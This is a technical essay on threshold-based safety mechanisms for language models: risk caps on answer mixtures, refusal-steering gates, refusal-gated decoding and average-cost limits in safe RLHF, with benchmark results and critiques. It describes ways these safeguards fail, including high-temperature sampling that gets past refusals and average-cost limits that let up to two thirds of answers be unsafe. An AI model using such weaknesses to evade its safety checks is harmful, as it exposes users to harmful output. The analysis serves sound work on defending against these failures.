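max over π, min over μ of M(π) − μσ(κ(R(π) − T)), with 0 ≤ μ ≤ β.

A sigmoid is positive everywhere, so the inner minimum is now always at μ = β. The multiplier no longer does anything, and the penalty never switches off. With the experimental settings of κ = 30 and β = 10, the problem is simply to maximise

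M(π) − 10σ(30(R(π) − T)).

In the −1/+1 form, this sigmoid is tanh(nx) with n = 15.

| R − T | Sigmoid penalty | Slope of sigmoid penalty | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.025 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 9.975 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | practically 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | practically 0 | 40 |

At the cap, the slope is κβ/4 = 75, so the penalty strongly discourages mixtures with that level of risk. But the penalty at the cap is already β/2 = 5, and no violation can add more than another 5. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh accept that the sigmoid may allow a slightly excessive risk in return for a large gain in helpfulness. However, the penalty for exceeding the cap by 0.2 is almost the same as for exceeding it by 4, so once a violation is worthwhile, the formula does almost nothing to keep it small.

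Whether a large violation is ever worthwhile depends on the fallback's helpfulness score. With T = 1, the fallback incurs almost no penalty and has a total value of about 0, so an answer far above the cap beats it only if M exceeds 10. Since h is the logarithm of a probability, it is at most 0, and M is therefore at most −h_fallback. If the fallback has a 1% probability of being helpful, M cannot exceed 4.6, and the penalty excludes answers far above the cap. If that probability is below 0.0045%, an answer's M can exceed 10, and the system may then choose that answer whatever its risk.

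In the three-answer example, the sigmoid makes the system more cautious. The best average risk falls from 1 to about 0.79, and the probability of the detailed answer falls from 14% to 8%. But the system is still fragile, because it still solves the same linear problem of picking the most helpful mixture at whatever average risk the sigmoid leads to. With the fourth answer on the list, raising its helpfulness from 1.28 to 1.29 changes the most likely reply from the cautious answer, at 92%, to the fourth answer, at 58%.

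The sigmoid also makes the problem harder to solve, because the objective is no longer linear and can have several local maxima above the cap. A solver that improves a mixture in small steps can start so far above the cap that the penalty is flat, and then move toward the most helpful answer regardless of risk.

### Which version the experiments used

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh describe the hard cap as the version to deploy, but they used the sigmoid, with T = 1, for their results on three benchmarks. HHH tests whether a model picks helpful, honest and harmless answers, TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, and SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. They used the hard cap in a comparison with per-answer thresholds on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and in a small test on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions.

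On SafetyBench, the sigmoid version chose the right option more often than six other ranking methods for four of the five language models tested. With GPT-OSS-20B, for example, it scored 60.1%, against 57.4% for the best alternative. On HHH and TruthfulQA, the differences were mostly within sampling error, and Nguyen and Tran-Thanh do not claim a clear advantage there. These accuracy figures don't measure how often the chosen mixture exceeded the cap.

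The 2025 version of the paper also words its safety question for TruthfulQA and SafetyBench in a way that conflicts with the formula. Answering "yes" means that the chatbot's answer is safe, but the formula counts "yes" as risk. The 2026 conference version prints the opposite question and reports the same detailed SafetyBench comparisons. The earlier wording may only be a misprint, but if the experiments used it without reversing the score, the cap limited safety instead of risk.

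Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared the two penalties directly on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Penalty | Accuracy | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Sigmoid | 43.66% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Linear | 51.36% | 38.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sigmoid | 50.00% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear | 50.40% | 16.77% |

With the sigmoid, the system never chose the fallback. The linear penalty was more accurate for both models, though for the larger one by only about three of the 662 questions. The main TruthfulQA result for the smaller model, 51.4%, matches the score with the linear penalty, even though the paper lists the sigmoid as its setting.

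The formula alone does not explain a fallback rate of exactly zero, because with T = 1 the two penalties should usually favour similar mixtures, with the sigmoid slightly more cautious. Many answers may have gained more than 10 in helpfulness over the fallback, or the solver may have got stuck on the flat part of the penalty. The crude accuracy measure checks whether an answer's wording is closer to the correct reference answers than to the incorrect ones, so part of the linear penalty's advantage may come from how the measure scores refusals. The comparison covers only one benchmark and two models, so the linear penalty's lead may not carry over to other tests.

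### The case against per-answer thresholds

A simpler rule would reject every answer whose probability of harm exceeds a cutoff and give the most helpful of the rest. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested this rule against the hard cap on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, each with 16 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Both rules used the same helpfulness scores and the same risk scores, from the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B. With T = −2, the hard cap's linear program selected a safe response for 419 requests. The best per-answer cutoff, 0.1, did so for 338, according to the paper's text.

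The difference of 81 is the main evidence for limiting average risk instead of filtering answers one at a time. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh examined 81 requests for which the cutoff led to an unsafe response, and found that it had rejected safe responses in every case. For 55 of these requests, Llama Guard had given the safe response a probability of harm between 0.1 and 0.5. A cutoff of 0.1 always rejects an answer that scores 0.15, but the linear program can include it if the rest of the mixture is safe enough. The conference summary of *Safety Game* also attributes the improvement to how the method chooses answers, since the risk judgments are the same.

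Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, identify another weakness of filtering and then taking the highest-scoring answer. The filter lets some unsafe answers through, and choosing the highest score can favour them. Suppose that 1% of generated answers wrongly pass the filter and also outscore every safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time when it chooses among 100 answers, and 99% of the time among 500. The danger is obvious on SORRY-Bench, where the most "helpful" response to a harmful request is often to comply. The linear program also maximises helpfulness using an imperfect risk score, so it can favour the classifier's mistakes too.

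The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's own table lists 392 safe selections for the 0.1 cutoff, not 338, which would shrink the difference from 81 to 27. The table's unsafe rate of 10.9% fits 392, since the remaining 48 requests are 10.9% of 440. Choosing the response that Llama Guard rated safest gave 436 safe selections, more than the linear program, although an external judge found the refusals chosen this way less informative.

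The result also depends heavily on T:

| Rule | Safe selections out of 440 | Average probability of an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 0.1 | 392 (338 in the text) | 10.9% |
| Cutoff 0.5 | 284 | 18.0% |
| Cutoff 0.9 | 226 | 22.0% |
| Linear program, T = −5 | 436 | 1.1% |
| Linear program, T = −2 | 419 | 15.5% |
| Linear program, T = 0 | 262 | 39.7% |
| Linear program, T = 1 | 170 | 50.3% |

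The original definition requires T to be at least 0, but the program beats the strictest cutoff only when T is well below 0. At T = 1, the value used on the other benchmarks, it does worse than every cutoff tested. A cap of −2 requires the mixture to score as safer than the fallback, so the fallback exceeds the cap. At T = −5, the program beats every tested cutoff on both measures, but results were still improving as the cutoff tightened to 0.1, the strictest value tried.

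*MultiRisk* (2025) sets several score thresholds at once to keep each type of risk within a budget. In a test that used Llama-Guard-3-8B, it gave more helpful results under the same budgets than an established method for setting thresholds.

The choice of rule matters less on ordinary requests. In the AlpacaEval test of 100 prompts, the linear program returned the fallback three times and the 0.1 cutoff never did. On the 50 prompts about sensitive subjects such as medicine and law, the cutoff's answers had an average probability of harm of 2.1%, compared with 3.1% for the linear program.

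### A limit on the mixture, not on the answer

Even the hard version does not limit the risk of each answer. In the three-answer example, one user in seven gets the detailed answer, whose extra risk is four times the cap. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves more generally that if the average of a nonnegative quantity may be at most μ, any share of cases below μ/τ can still exceed a higher limit τ. An average limit of 1 therefore allows almost a quarter of cases to exceed 4.

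The logarithmic scores weaken the cap further. In the example, an extra risk of 1 corresponds to a 2.7% probability of harm, but the mixture that meets this cap has an average probability of about 9%. Averaging logarithms gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, which can be far below the ordinary average when one answer is much riskier than the others.

Extra risk can also be negative, so a very safe answer can offset a very dangerous one. Suppose T = 0 and the fallback again has a 1% probability of harm. The other candidates are a firmer refusal with a 0.01% probability of harm and a harmful answer with a 90% probability. Their extra risks are about −4.6 and +4.5. If only the harmful answer is more helpful than the fallback, the best mixture gives the harmful answer 50.6% of the time and the firmer refusal otherwise. Its average extra risk is zero, which meets the cap.

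The published algorithm then returns the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random, which can make the system safer. On SORRY-Bench with T = −2, random draws would give an unsafe response to about 68 of the 440 requests, but the most probable response was unsafe for 21. In the example with two refusals, however, the most probable answer is the harmful one, so every user who asks the question receives it.

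## Refusal switches in language models, hard and softened

*Safety Game* chooses among finished answers. Other defences act while a language model is still writing, through a gate inside the model. At each layer, the model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers average the hidden states from two groups of examples, such as harmful and safe responses, and the difference between the averages gives a direction. The score s of a new hidden state measures how far it points in that direction. A gate g then sets how much of a safety correction to apply:

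output = original + g(s) · correction.

A hard gate sets g to 1 when the score s is positive and to 0 otherwise, while a soft gate applies part of the correction when s is near zero.

Four systems from 2026 use such gates or close relatives, and all four leave the language model's weights unchanged. When their designers use gradient descent to learn a correction or a classifier, they train it without the gate and set the threshold afterwards. The sign function's flat slope therefore doesn't hinder training. Softening these gates changes what happens to scores near the threshold but can't help training, so the tests below don't show whether tanh is a good training surrogate.

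### Where the threshold comes from

Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, put the threshold halfway between the two groups. Let a be the average hidden state for harmful responses, b the average for safe ones, and m = (a + b)/2 their midpoint. Expanding the squared distances gives

‖h − a‖² < ‖h − b‖² exactly when (h − m)·(a − b) > 0.

Their score is (h − m)·(a − b)/‖a − b‖, so a positive score means the hidden state h is closer to the harmful average.

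Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, also set the threshold at zero but subtract no midpoint. Using only harmful prompts, they subtract the average hidden state of those the model answers from the average of those it refuses. The score is the cosine similarity between this refusal direction and the prompt's hidden state, averaged over all layers. A score of zero means the two are at right angles on average, and the geometry does not guarantee that this value separates harmful from harmless prompts.

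In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use 180 labelled prompts to choose the threshold. Among the thresholds that switch the correction on for at most 5% of the harmless prompts, they pick the one that catches the largest number of harmful prompts.

### A clipped tanh in a diffusion model

Yusuf and colleagues tested the softening most directly. Their method, SADDER, works on text diffusion models, which start from noise and revise a whole passage over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. At each step, the model predicts a probability distribution p over the possible tokens at each position. SADDER estimates a second distribution, p_unsafe, from a stored set of unsafe texts and pushes the prediction away from it:

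p_new = p + ηβ · g(s) · (p − p_unsafe).

The designer sets the strength η, and β grows as the current text becomes more like the unsafe texts. Setting g = 1 at every position gives the earlier method, SAD.

The soft version replaces the hard gate with

g(s) = max(2σ(s/τ) − 1, 0).

Since 2σ(u) − 1 = tanh(u/2), this is

g(s) = max(tanh(s/(2τ)), 0),

the positive half of tanh(ns) with n = 1/(2τ). Yusuf and colleagues tried τ = 30, 70 and 100, which correspond to n = 1/60, 1/140 and 1/200. The gate reaches one half at scores of about 33, 77 and 110.

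A proof by Yusuf and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect a graded gate to do better. They show that the correction is exact when ηβg equals the odds π/(1 − π), where π is the probability that the position is unsafe. These odds rise smoothly with π, whereas a hard gate jumps. But the odds have no upper limit, while tanh levels off at 1, and the score has no proven relation to π.

The clipped curve also lies at or below the hard gate for every score, so softening can only weaken the correction at a given η. The effect is similar to lowering η at the low-scoring positions.

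The test used two models, Duo and UDLM, in which any token can change at any step. Each continued 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to toxic text, and Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the results. With the hard gate, the share of unsafe continuations was as follows (mean and standard deviation over five random seeds):

| Strength η | Duo | UDLM |
|---|---|---|
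| No correction | 51.3 ± 1.8% | 68.5 ± 2.5% |
| 30,000 | 47.1 ± 4.1% | 57.9 ± 2.1% |
| 50,000 | 45.2 ± 2.3% | 51.9 ± 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 45.1 ± 2.7% | 48.0 ± 2.6% |
| 150,000 | 44.1 ± 1.8% | 45.9 ± 1.7% |

Yusuf and colleagues ran the soft gates with three seeds each. On UDLM, all four gates matched in unsafe rate and text quality at every strength. On Duo, the hard gate tended to give fewer unsafe continuations, but its continuations of harmless prompts were less similar to the reference texts, as one would expect if softening weakens the correction. These differences were smaller than the variation between seeds, however, and Yusuf and colleagues kept the hard gate because it has no τ to tune.

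The agreement on UDLM may be weak evidence about soft gates. Halving η from 100,000 to 50,000 raises the unsafe rate by about 4 points, so gate values around one half should have had a visible effect. The four gates most likely agreed because most of the positive scores were far above the transition band. At τ = 100, the gate exceeds 0.9 once the score passes 294, so if most scores were that high, the four gates were nearly identical in practice.

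On Duo, the test was too small to exclude a sizeable difference between the hard and soft gates. If the soft runs vary as much as the hard ones, comparing five seeds with three leaves an uncertainty of about ±3 points at the highest strength and ±7 at the lowest. The hard gate's benefit is 7.2 points at the highest strength and 4.2 at the lowest. If the runs are independent, averaging over all four strengths would narrow the uncertainty to about ±2 points, against an average benefit of 5.9. That would be enough to rule out a soft gate that loses most of the benefit, but not one that loses a quarter of it. To detect a one-point difference reliably at a single strength, Yusuf and colleagues would have needed more than 100 seeds per gate.

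Another of their experiments suggests that the gate's exact shape matters little here. On two other diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, they compared the gate with choosing the same number of positions at random. Relative to random choice, the gate lowered LLaDA's unsafe rate by 3.3 points on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and raised Dream's by 3.4 points on prompts from BeaverTails. The other two comparisons were inconclusive. If random positions often do about as well as the gate's, weighting borderline positions slightly differently is unlikely to matter much.

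### A second chance for near-misses

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of softening. At high temperatures, which make a language model's random choice of tokens more varied, the model sometimes answers a request that it would refuse under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Refusal-Gated Decoding therefore first generates a short probe greedily and compares it with a list of known refusal openings. As soon as the probe matches none of them, the system discards it and samples an answer normally. Otherwise, it returns the greedy refusal.

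With this hard rule, 98.3% of greedy refusals survived at temperature 2.0 across seven models and three datasets, up from 91.9% without it. Howard and colleagues describe this as an empirical result, not a guarantee. But the answer to every prompt the system releases comes exactly from the model's unchanged distribution, because the system discards the probe.

Under the soft rule, when the greedy token doesn't fit a refusal, the system adds up the probabilities of the likely tokens that would fit. If the total is at least ρ, it appends the most probable of them and continues. This is still a hard threshold, but it applies to the total probability, and it moves the boundary instead of smoothing it. Any probe that passes the hard rule also passes the soft one, so the soft rule can only add refusals.

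Howard and colleagues tested ρ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on Llama-3.1-8B with ten seeds. The table gives results at temperature 2.0. The last column shows how often the model refused or answered as the dataset's label says it should:

| Dataset | Rule | Greedy refusals preserved | Agreement with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (200 prompts) | Hard | 100% | 89.35% |
| | Soft, ρ = 0.20 | 100% | 88.50% |
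| | Soft, ρ = 0.05 | 100% | 84.00% |
| XSTest (450 prompts) | Hard | 99.81% | 90.87% |
| | Soft, ρ = 0.20 | 99.95% | 89.67% |
| | Soft, ρ = 0.05 | 99.95% | 87.98% |
| WildJailbreak (2,000 prompts) | Hard | 98.54% | 83.80% |
| | Soft, ρ = 0.20 | 98.67% | 84.44% |
| | Soft, ρ = 0.05 | 99.26% | 85.28% |

The soft rule helped only on WildJailbreak. On the other two datasets, the hard rule already preserved almost every refusal, and the soft rule's added refusals fell mostly on harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak at ρ = 0.05, the soft rule handled about 30 more prompts correctly, but the rise in preserved refusals accounts for at most 14 of them. The rest must be harmful requests that the model would have answered even under greedy decoding, so the soft rule was making the model stricter. Over all 2,650 prompts, agreement was almost the same, at 85.4% for the hard rule and 85.6% for the soft one.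 The soft rule also lengthened the probe on prompts the model doesn't refuse, from 1.4 to 4.2 tokens on WildJailbreak.

These differences are steadier than those on Duo because the greedy probe involves no random draws. They also have the same direction at all three temperatures tested. Llama was a weak choice of model for this test, however, because the hard rule missed only 2.5% of its greedy refusals, the lowest rate of the seven models. The hard rule missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's, so a rule that rescues near-misses would have had far more to rescue on that model.

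Howard and colleagues found a better way to treat borderline cases, which is to give them a second test instead of a partial correction. A small classifier reads the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt and estimates the probability of a refusal, which is compared with two hard thresholds. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probability of 0.97 or more triggers the greedy response, 0.21 or less leads straight to normal sampling, and the text probe decides the cases in between. On WildJailbreak, this cut the share of prompts where the system's decision differed from the model's own greedy decision from 10.5% to 7.4%. It also reduced the added response time for prompts that the models don't refuse, from 2–4% to at most 0.5% across the seven models.

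### How many scores lie near the threshold

Softening matters only if some scores fall in the transition band. Kwon and colleagues did not test a soft gate, but their threshold test shows where the scores lie. When ALTSTEER's gate opens, the system pushes the hidden state towards refusal and then increasingly towards a constructive alternative. In the table, precision is the share of gate openings that involve a harmful prompt, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that open the gate:

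| Threshold | Llama-3.1-8B precision | Llama-3.1-8B recall | Qwen2.5-7B precision | Qwen2.5-7B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.417 | 0.967 | 0.394 | 1.000 |
| −0.1 | 0.647 | 0.967 | 0.411 | 0.967 |
| 0 | 0.959 | 0.765 | 0.989 | 0.806 |
| +0.1 | 1.000 | 0.674 | 0.999 | 0.593 |
| +0.2 | 1.000 | 0.563 | 1.000 | 0.010 |

(The Llama row for −0.1 contains a misprint. Its precision and recall give an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, of 0.775, but the paper prints 0.743.)

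Zero had the best F1 score of the five thresholds on both models, 0.851 on Llama and 0.888 on Qwen. Kwon and colleagues do not claim that zero is optimal in general. The steps of 0.1 are coarse, since one step in either direction changes Qwen's results drastically. An untested threshold such as 0.03 might do better than zero.

On Qwen, almost every score lies close to the threshold. The figures imply that about 90% of the harmless prompts score between −0.1 and 0, and about 80% of the harmful ones between 0 and 0.2. If a designer softened this gate with n = 10, the clipped curve max(tanh(10s), 0) would apply no correction to the harmless prompts, but the 21% of harmful prompts that score between 0 and 0.1 would get at most 76% of the correction. The unclipped curve σ(20s) would be much worse, because it would apply between 12% and 50% of the correction to most harmless prompts.

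The choice of score matters more than fine adjustments to the threshold. Using one layer instead of the average over all layers, with the threshold still at zero, opened Qwen's gate for every prompt. Kwon and colleagues also tested CAST, an earlier method that tunes its threshold by search. CAST's gate opened on many mathematics questions, and Llama's accuracy on the school-maths test GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4% with CAST, but only to 74.3% with ALTSTEER.

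In REACT, by contrast, few scores seem to lie near the threshold. The system makes a single change to the hidden state at the third token of a model's written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues varied the cap on false alarms used to set the threshold, and measured the results on the 8-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

| Cap on false alarms | Harmless prompts corrected | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
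|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 2% | 0.73% | 5.40% | 81.81% |
| 5% | 4.67% | 5.40% | 81.81% |
| 10% | 5.93% | 5.40% | 81.81% |
| No gate | 100% | 10.67% | 81.81% |

The last column covers 273 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT set. Without the correction, only about 29% of the responses were safe. The result is the same with and without a gate, which suggests that these requests score well above every threshold tried.

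The constant refusal rate for harmless prompts is weaker evidence. Correcting every harmless prompt raises the refusal rate by about 5.3 points, so correcting another 5% of them should raise it by only about 0.3 points, which is about how much it varies between seeds. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the threshold may not carry over to other languages, subjects or groups of users, and advise recalibrating it before deployment.

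### What a partial correction does

For a score inside the band, the effect of softening the gate depends on how well a weakened correction works, since a gate value of one half is the same as a correction at half strength. Zhang and colleagues measured this without the gate. With REACT's learned correction, 78.4% of responses to StrongREJECT requests were safe at full strength and 76.6% at half strength. With a correction equal to the difference between the safe and unsafe averages, the share fell from 80.8% to 36.1%, compared with 30.7% without any correction. A gate value of one half would therefore take away little of the learned correction's benefit but nearly all of the other's.

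ALTSTEER's corrections are also plain differences of averages, and their effect drops quickly when they are scaled down. On Llama, 74.6% of responses to harmful prompts offered a constructive alternative at the chosen strengths. Halving the push towards alternatives while keeping the push towards refusal at full strength reduced this to 32.8%, compared with 24.5% for the unmodified model.

REACT's correction behaves much like a switch because it works almost entirely by changing one token. Zhang and colleagues recorded the first token the model produced after the correction changed its hidden state, then forced the unmodified model to use that token. This alone raised the share of safe responses by 49.6 points, compared with 50.7 for the full correction. When they changed the hidden state but forced the model to keep its original next token, the gain disappeared. A soft gate could change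 how often the token changes, but each response would still contain either the original token or the new one.

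## Average cost limits in training from human feedback

The gates in the previous section do not change a model's weights. Developers also build safety into the weights by training the model on human judgements of its answers. The threshold is then a limit, applied during training, on how harmful the answers may be, and no gate has to run afterwards. A widely used version limits the average harmfulness of the answers rather than the harmfulness of each one.

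### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score R, so that σ(R₁ − R₂) matches the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second. A policy gradient then adjusts the language model to raise the average reward of its sampled answers. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, since maximising the reward alone tends to degrade the text.

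A single reward has to combine helpfulness and safety, which conflict when someone asks for help with a crime. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore trained two models. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model C.

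Rankings alone cannot fix the point where harm begins, because adding a constant to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged. The labels fix it. Let s be +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. For a pair in which the first answer is the more harmful, the loss is

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂).

The last two terms push the cost C above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. σ(C) then estimates the probability that an answer is harmful, and sgn(C) classifies it as harmful or harmless. A cost model trained on the data from all the training rounds classified 85.8% of test answers correctly.

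In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the rankings can outweigh the labels. In their example, crowdworkers always judge one harmless answer more harmful than an even safer one, whose cost is −0.9. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and the harmless answer ends up with a cost of about +0.1, on the harmful side. However, the loss above includes both labels every time it includes a comparison, so the comparisons never outnumber the labels. The label and comparison gradients for the harmless answer then cancel where σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), which gives C = −0.45. Pandit and colleagues also tested a Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled answers. It classified 422 of the 466 harmless ones as harmful, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 85.8%.

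### Safe answers that pay for unsafe ones

Dai and colleagues first write down the hard rule, which is C ≤ 0 for every answer the model can give. They see no straightforward way to guarantee this with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where the constant d makes the limit stricter or looser. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average is above the limit and falls once it is below. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still presents Safe RLHF as a limit on average cost.

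The hard rule uses only the sign of C, whereas the average uses C itself. As a surrogate, C has one advantage over tanh, since its slope is 1 at every distance from the threshold. But, like the extra risk in *Safety Game*, it has no floor, so an answer that is already harmless keeps earning credit as its cost falls further. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the result "safety compensation". They give an example with two prompts, whose answers cost −10 and +5:

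| Quantity averaged | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −10 | 5 | −2.5 |
| sgn(C) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| H(C), the share of violations | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| σ(C), the estimated probability of harm | 0.00005 | 0.993 | 0.497 |
| max(C, 0) | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The average cost is well below zero although half the answers are unsafe. More generally, if the safe answers cost −a on average and the unsafe ones cost b, the limit with d = 0 allows a share of unsafe answers up to

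a/(a + b).

With a = 10 and b = 5, up to two thirds of the answers can be unsafe. A positive d lowers this maximum to (a − d)/(a + b), but the model can raise it again by further lowering the cost of its safe answers.

The credit that an average cost limit gives for lowering an already negative cost has little to do with actual harm. Lowering a cost from −3 to −10 reduces the estimated probability of harm by less than five percentage points, from 4.7% to 0.005%. But it also lowers the total cost by 7 units, enough to offset an answer with a cost of +5, which is almost certainly harmful.

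Training with a limit on average cost can still coincide with a large drop in harmful answers. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds, and the share of its answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Between rounds, the team also collected new prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the model and trained new reward and cost models, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the limit on average cost.

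### A hard switch in the reward

The missing slope of the sign function did not force Dai and colleagues to average C. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of open models, describes separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. In outline, its combined reward switches between them at a threshold t:

reward = safety score, if the safety score is below t,
reward = helpfulness score, otherwise.

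This reward jumps at t, but the jump needs no surrogate, because a policy gradient uses only the reward's value.

Suppose t = 0.2 and a model chooses between two answers. Answer A has a safety score of 0.1 and a helpfulness score of 0.9, and B has 0.8 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6. If p is the probability of A, the slope of the average reward in A's log-odds is

p(1 − p)(0.1 − 0.6),

or −0.125 at p = 0.5, so training makes A less likely. If A's safety score were 0.21, its reward would be 0.9, the slope would be +0.075, and training would make A more likely. The threshold keeps its full effect, without any smoothing.

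*Llama 2* also used rejection sampling, which generates several answers, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model to imitate it. This method, too, needs only the reward's value.

With a hard switch, small errors near the threshold can reverse the direction of training. The Llama 2 safety model ranked 94.3% of pairs correctly when people saw a significant difference between the answers, but only 55.3% when they saw almost none. This suggests that its scores do not separate similar answers reliably, although the figures measure rankings rather than decisions at t.

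Safe RLHF could likewise have assigned a cost of 1 to each answer with C > 0 and limited the average cost to, say, 5%, which is exactly a limit on the hard count. This would give a weaker signal on prompts where every sampled answer is harmful, because an answer at C = 1 would get the same cost as one at C = 8. Dai and colleagues have some evidence that a finer ranking helps. When they used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with the cost model trained on both rankings and labels.

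### Counting only the excess

Peng and colleagues keep the graded cost for harmful answers but remove the credit for harmless ones. They call a model "expected safe" if its average cost is at most zero, and "critically safe" if every answer it gives has C ≤ 0. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces C with the rectifier max(C, 0) and maximises

E[R] − λE[max(C, 0)],

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

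The rectifier is continuous, yet it encodes the hard rule exactly. It is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero with probability 1:

E[max(C, 0)] = 0 exactly when P(C > 0) = 0.

This is consistent with the earlier result that every continuous curve is off by at least 1 somewhere near the sign function's jump. The rectifier only has to be zero for allowed answers and positive for all others, so it does not have to match the sign function's values.

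The equivalence holds only for a limit of zero. If E[max(C, 0)] is 0.01, every answer may violate the threshold slightly, with C = 0.01, or one in 500 may have C = 5 while the rest comply. A small average therefore rules out frequent large violations, but it does not limit the share of answers over the threshold.

#### A starting point that already met the limit

To isolate the compensation effect, Peng and colleagues selected a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B had a negative average cost although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Because this average already satisfies the limit, Safe RLHF puts little pressure on the model to improve. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, but only a few were unsafe with RePO. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

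They also trained two models on a general set of prompts and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method that aims at an average limit but learns directly from preference pairs:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Answers with C ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4o | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
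| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

When Llama 3.2-3B is trained with Safe RLHF, its average cost is almost 7 below the limit, but 23% of its answers violate the rule because low-cost answers compensate for high-cost ones in the average. RePO reduces the violation rate to 8.5%.

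The comparison does not isolate the rectifier's effect as well as Peng and colleagues suggest. For Alpaca-7B, they compared their own model with versions that other teams had trained and released. For Llama 3.2-3B, they trained all the models but gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF. The cost model that scored the answers had also guided RePO's training. GPT-4o judged answers to mostly different prompts and rated far fewer safe, but it still ranked RePO first.

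### What a finite penalty gives up

Peng and colleagues prove that their objective is equivalent to the hard rule if λ can grow without limit, because any model with a positive average violation then incurs an infinite penalty. With a finite λ, as with the linear penalty in *Safety Game*, a violation is still worthwhile if it adds more than λ units of reward per unit of cost. If an answer has a cost of 0.1 and a reward 3 higher than the best safe answer's, the safe answer is the better choice only when λ is above 30.

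If there are finitely many answers, some finite λ is large enough for all of them, which is why optimisation researchers call the rectifier an exact penalty. A squared penalty lacks this property when the cost can vary continuously, because its slope is zero at the threshold and very small violations are barely penalised. The λ that the rectifier needs can still be very large when a much more helpful answer is barely over the threshold.

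A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text a nonzero probability. If any of those texts is harmful, E[max(C, 0)] is positive and the model is not critically safe in the strict sense. RePO's λ never falls, and it keeps growing as long as any sampled answer violates the rule, so Peng and colleagues cap it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama 3.2-3B.

Their algorithm also departs from the objective in the theorem. It sorts each batch with a hard test, C ≤ 0. Safe answers contribute only their reward term, while unsafe ones contribute

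(reward term − λ · cost term)/(1 + λ).

The division keeps the two groups on a similar scale, but it also keeps the cost term's weight, λ/(1 + λ), below 1 however large λ becomes. The penalty therefore cannot exceed the reward being maximized on safe answers. In the Alpaca-7B run, separate scaling factors gave cost ten times the weight of reward, which partly offsets this limit.

The cost term also measures each answer against the cost V that a second network, the critic, expects for the prompt. If we treat each answer as a single choice and ignore the safeguards that limit the size of an update, the cost part of the update follows the slope of

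E[max(C, 0)] − V · P(C > 0),

with V held fixed. Take a prompt that the model answers harmfully nine times in ten, at C = 8, and otherwise harmlessly, at C = −2. Then V = 7, and the pressure against the harmful answer is proportional to 8 − 7 = 1, instead of the 8 that the true penalty would give. If only one answer in ten is harmful, V = −1 and the pressure rises to 9. The algorithm thus pushes hardest on prompts that the model already handles fairly well.

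### The case for keeping the average

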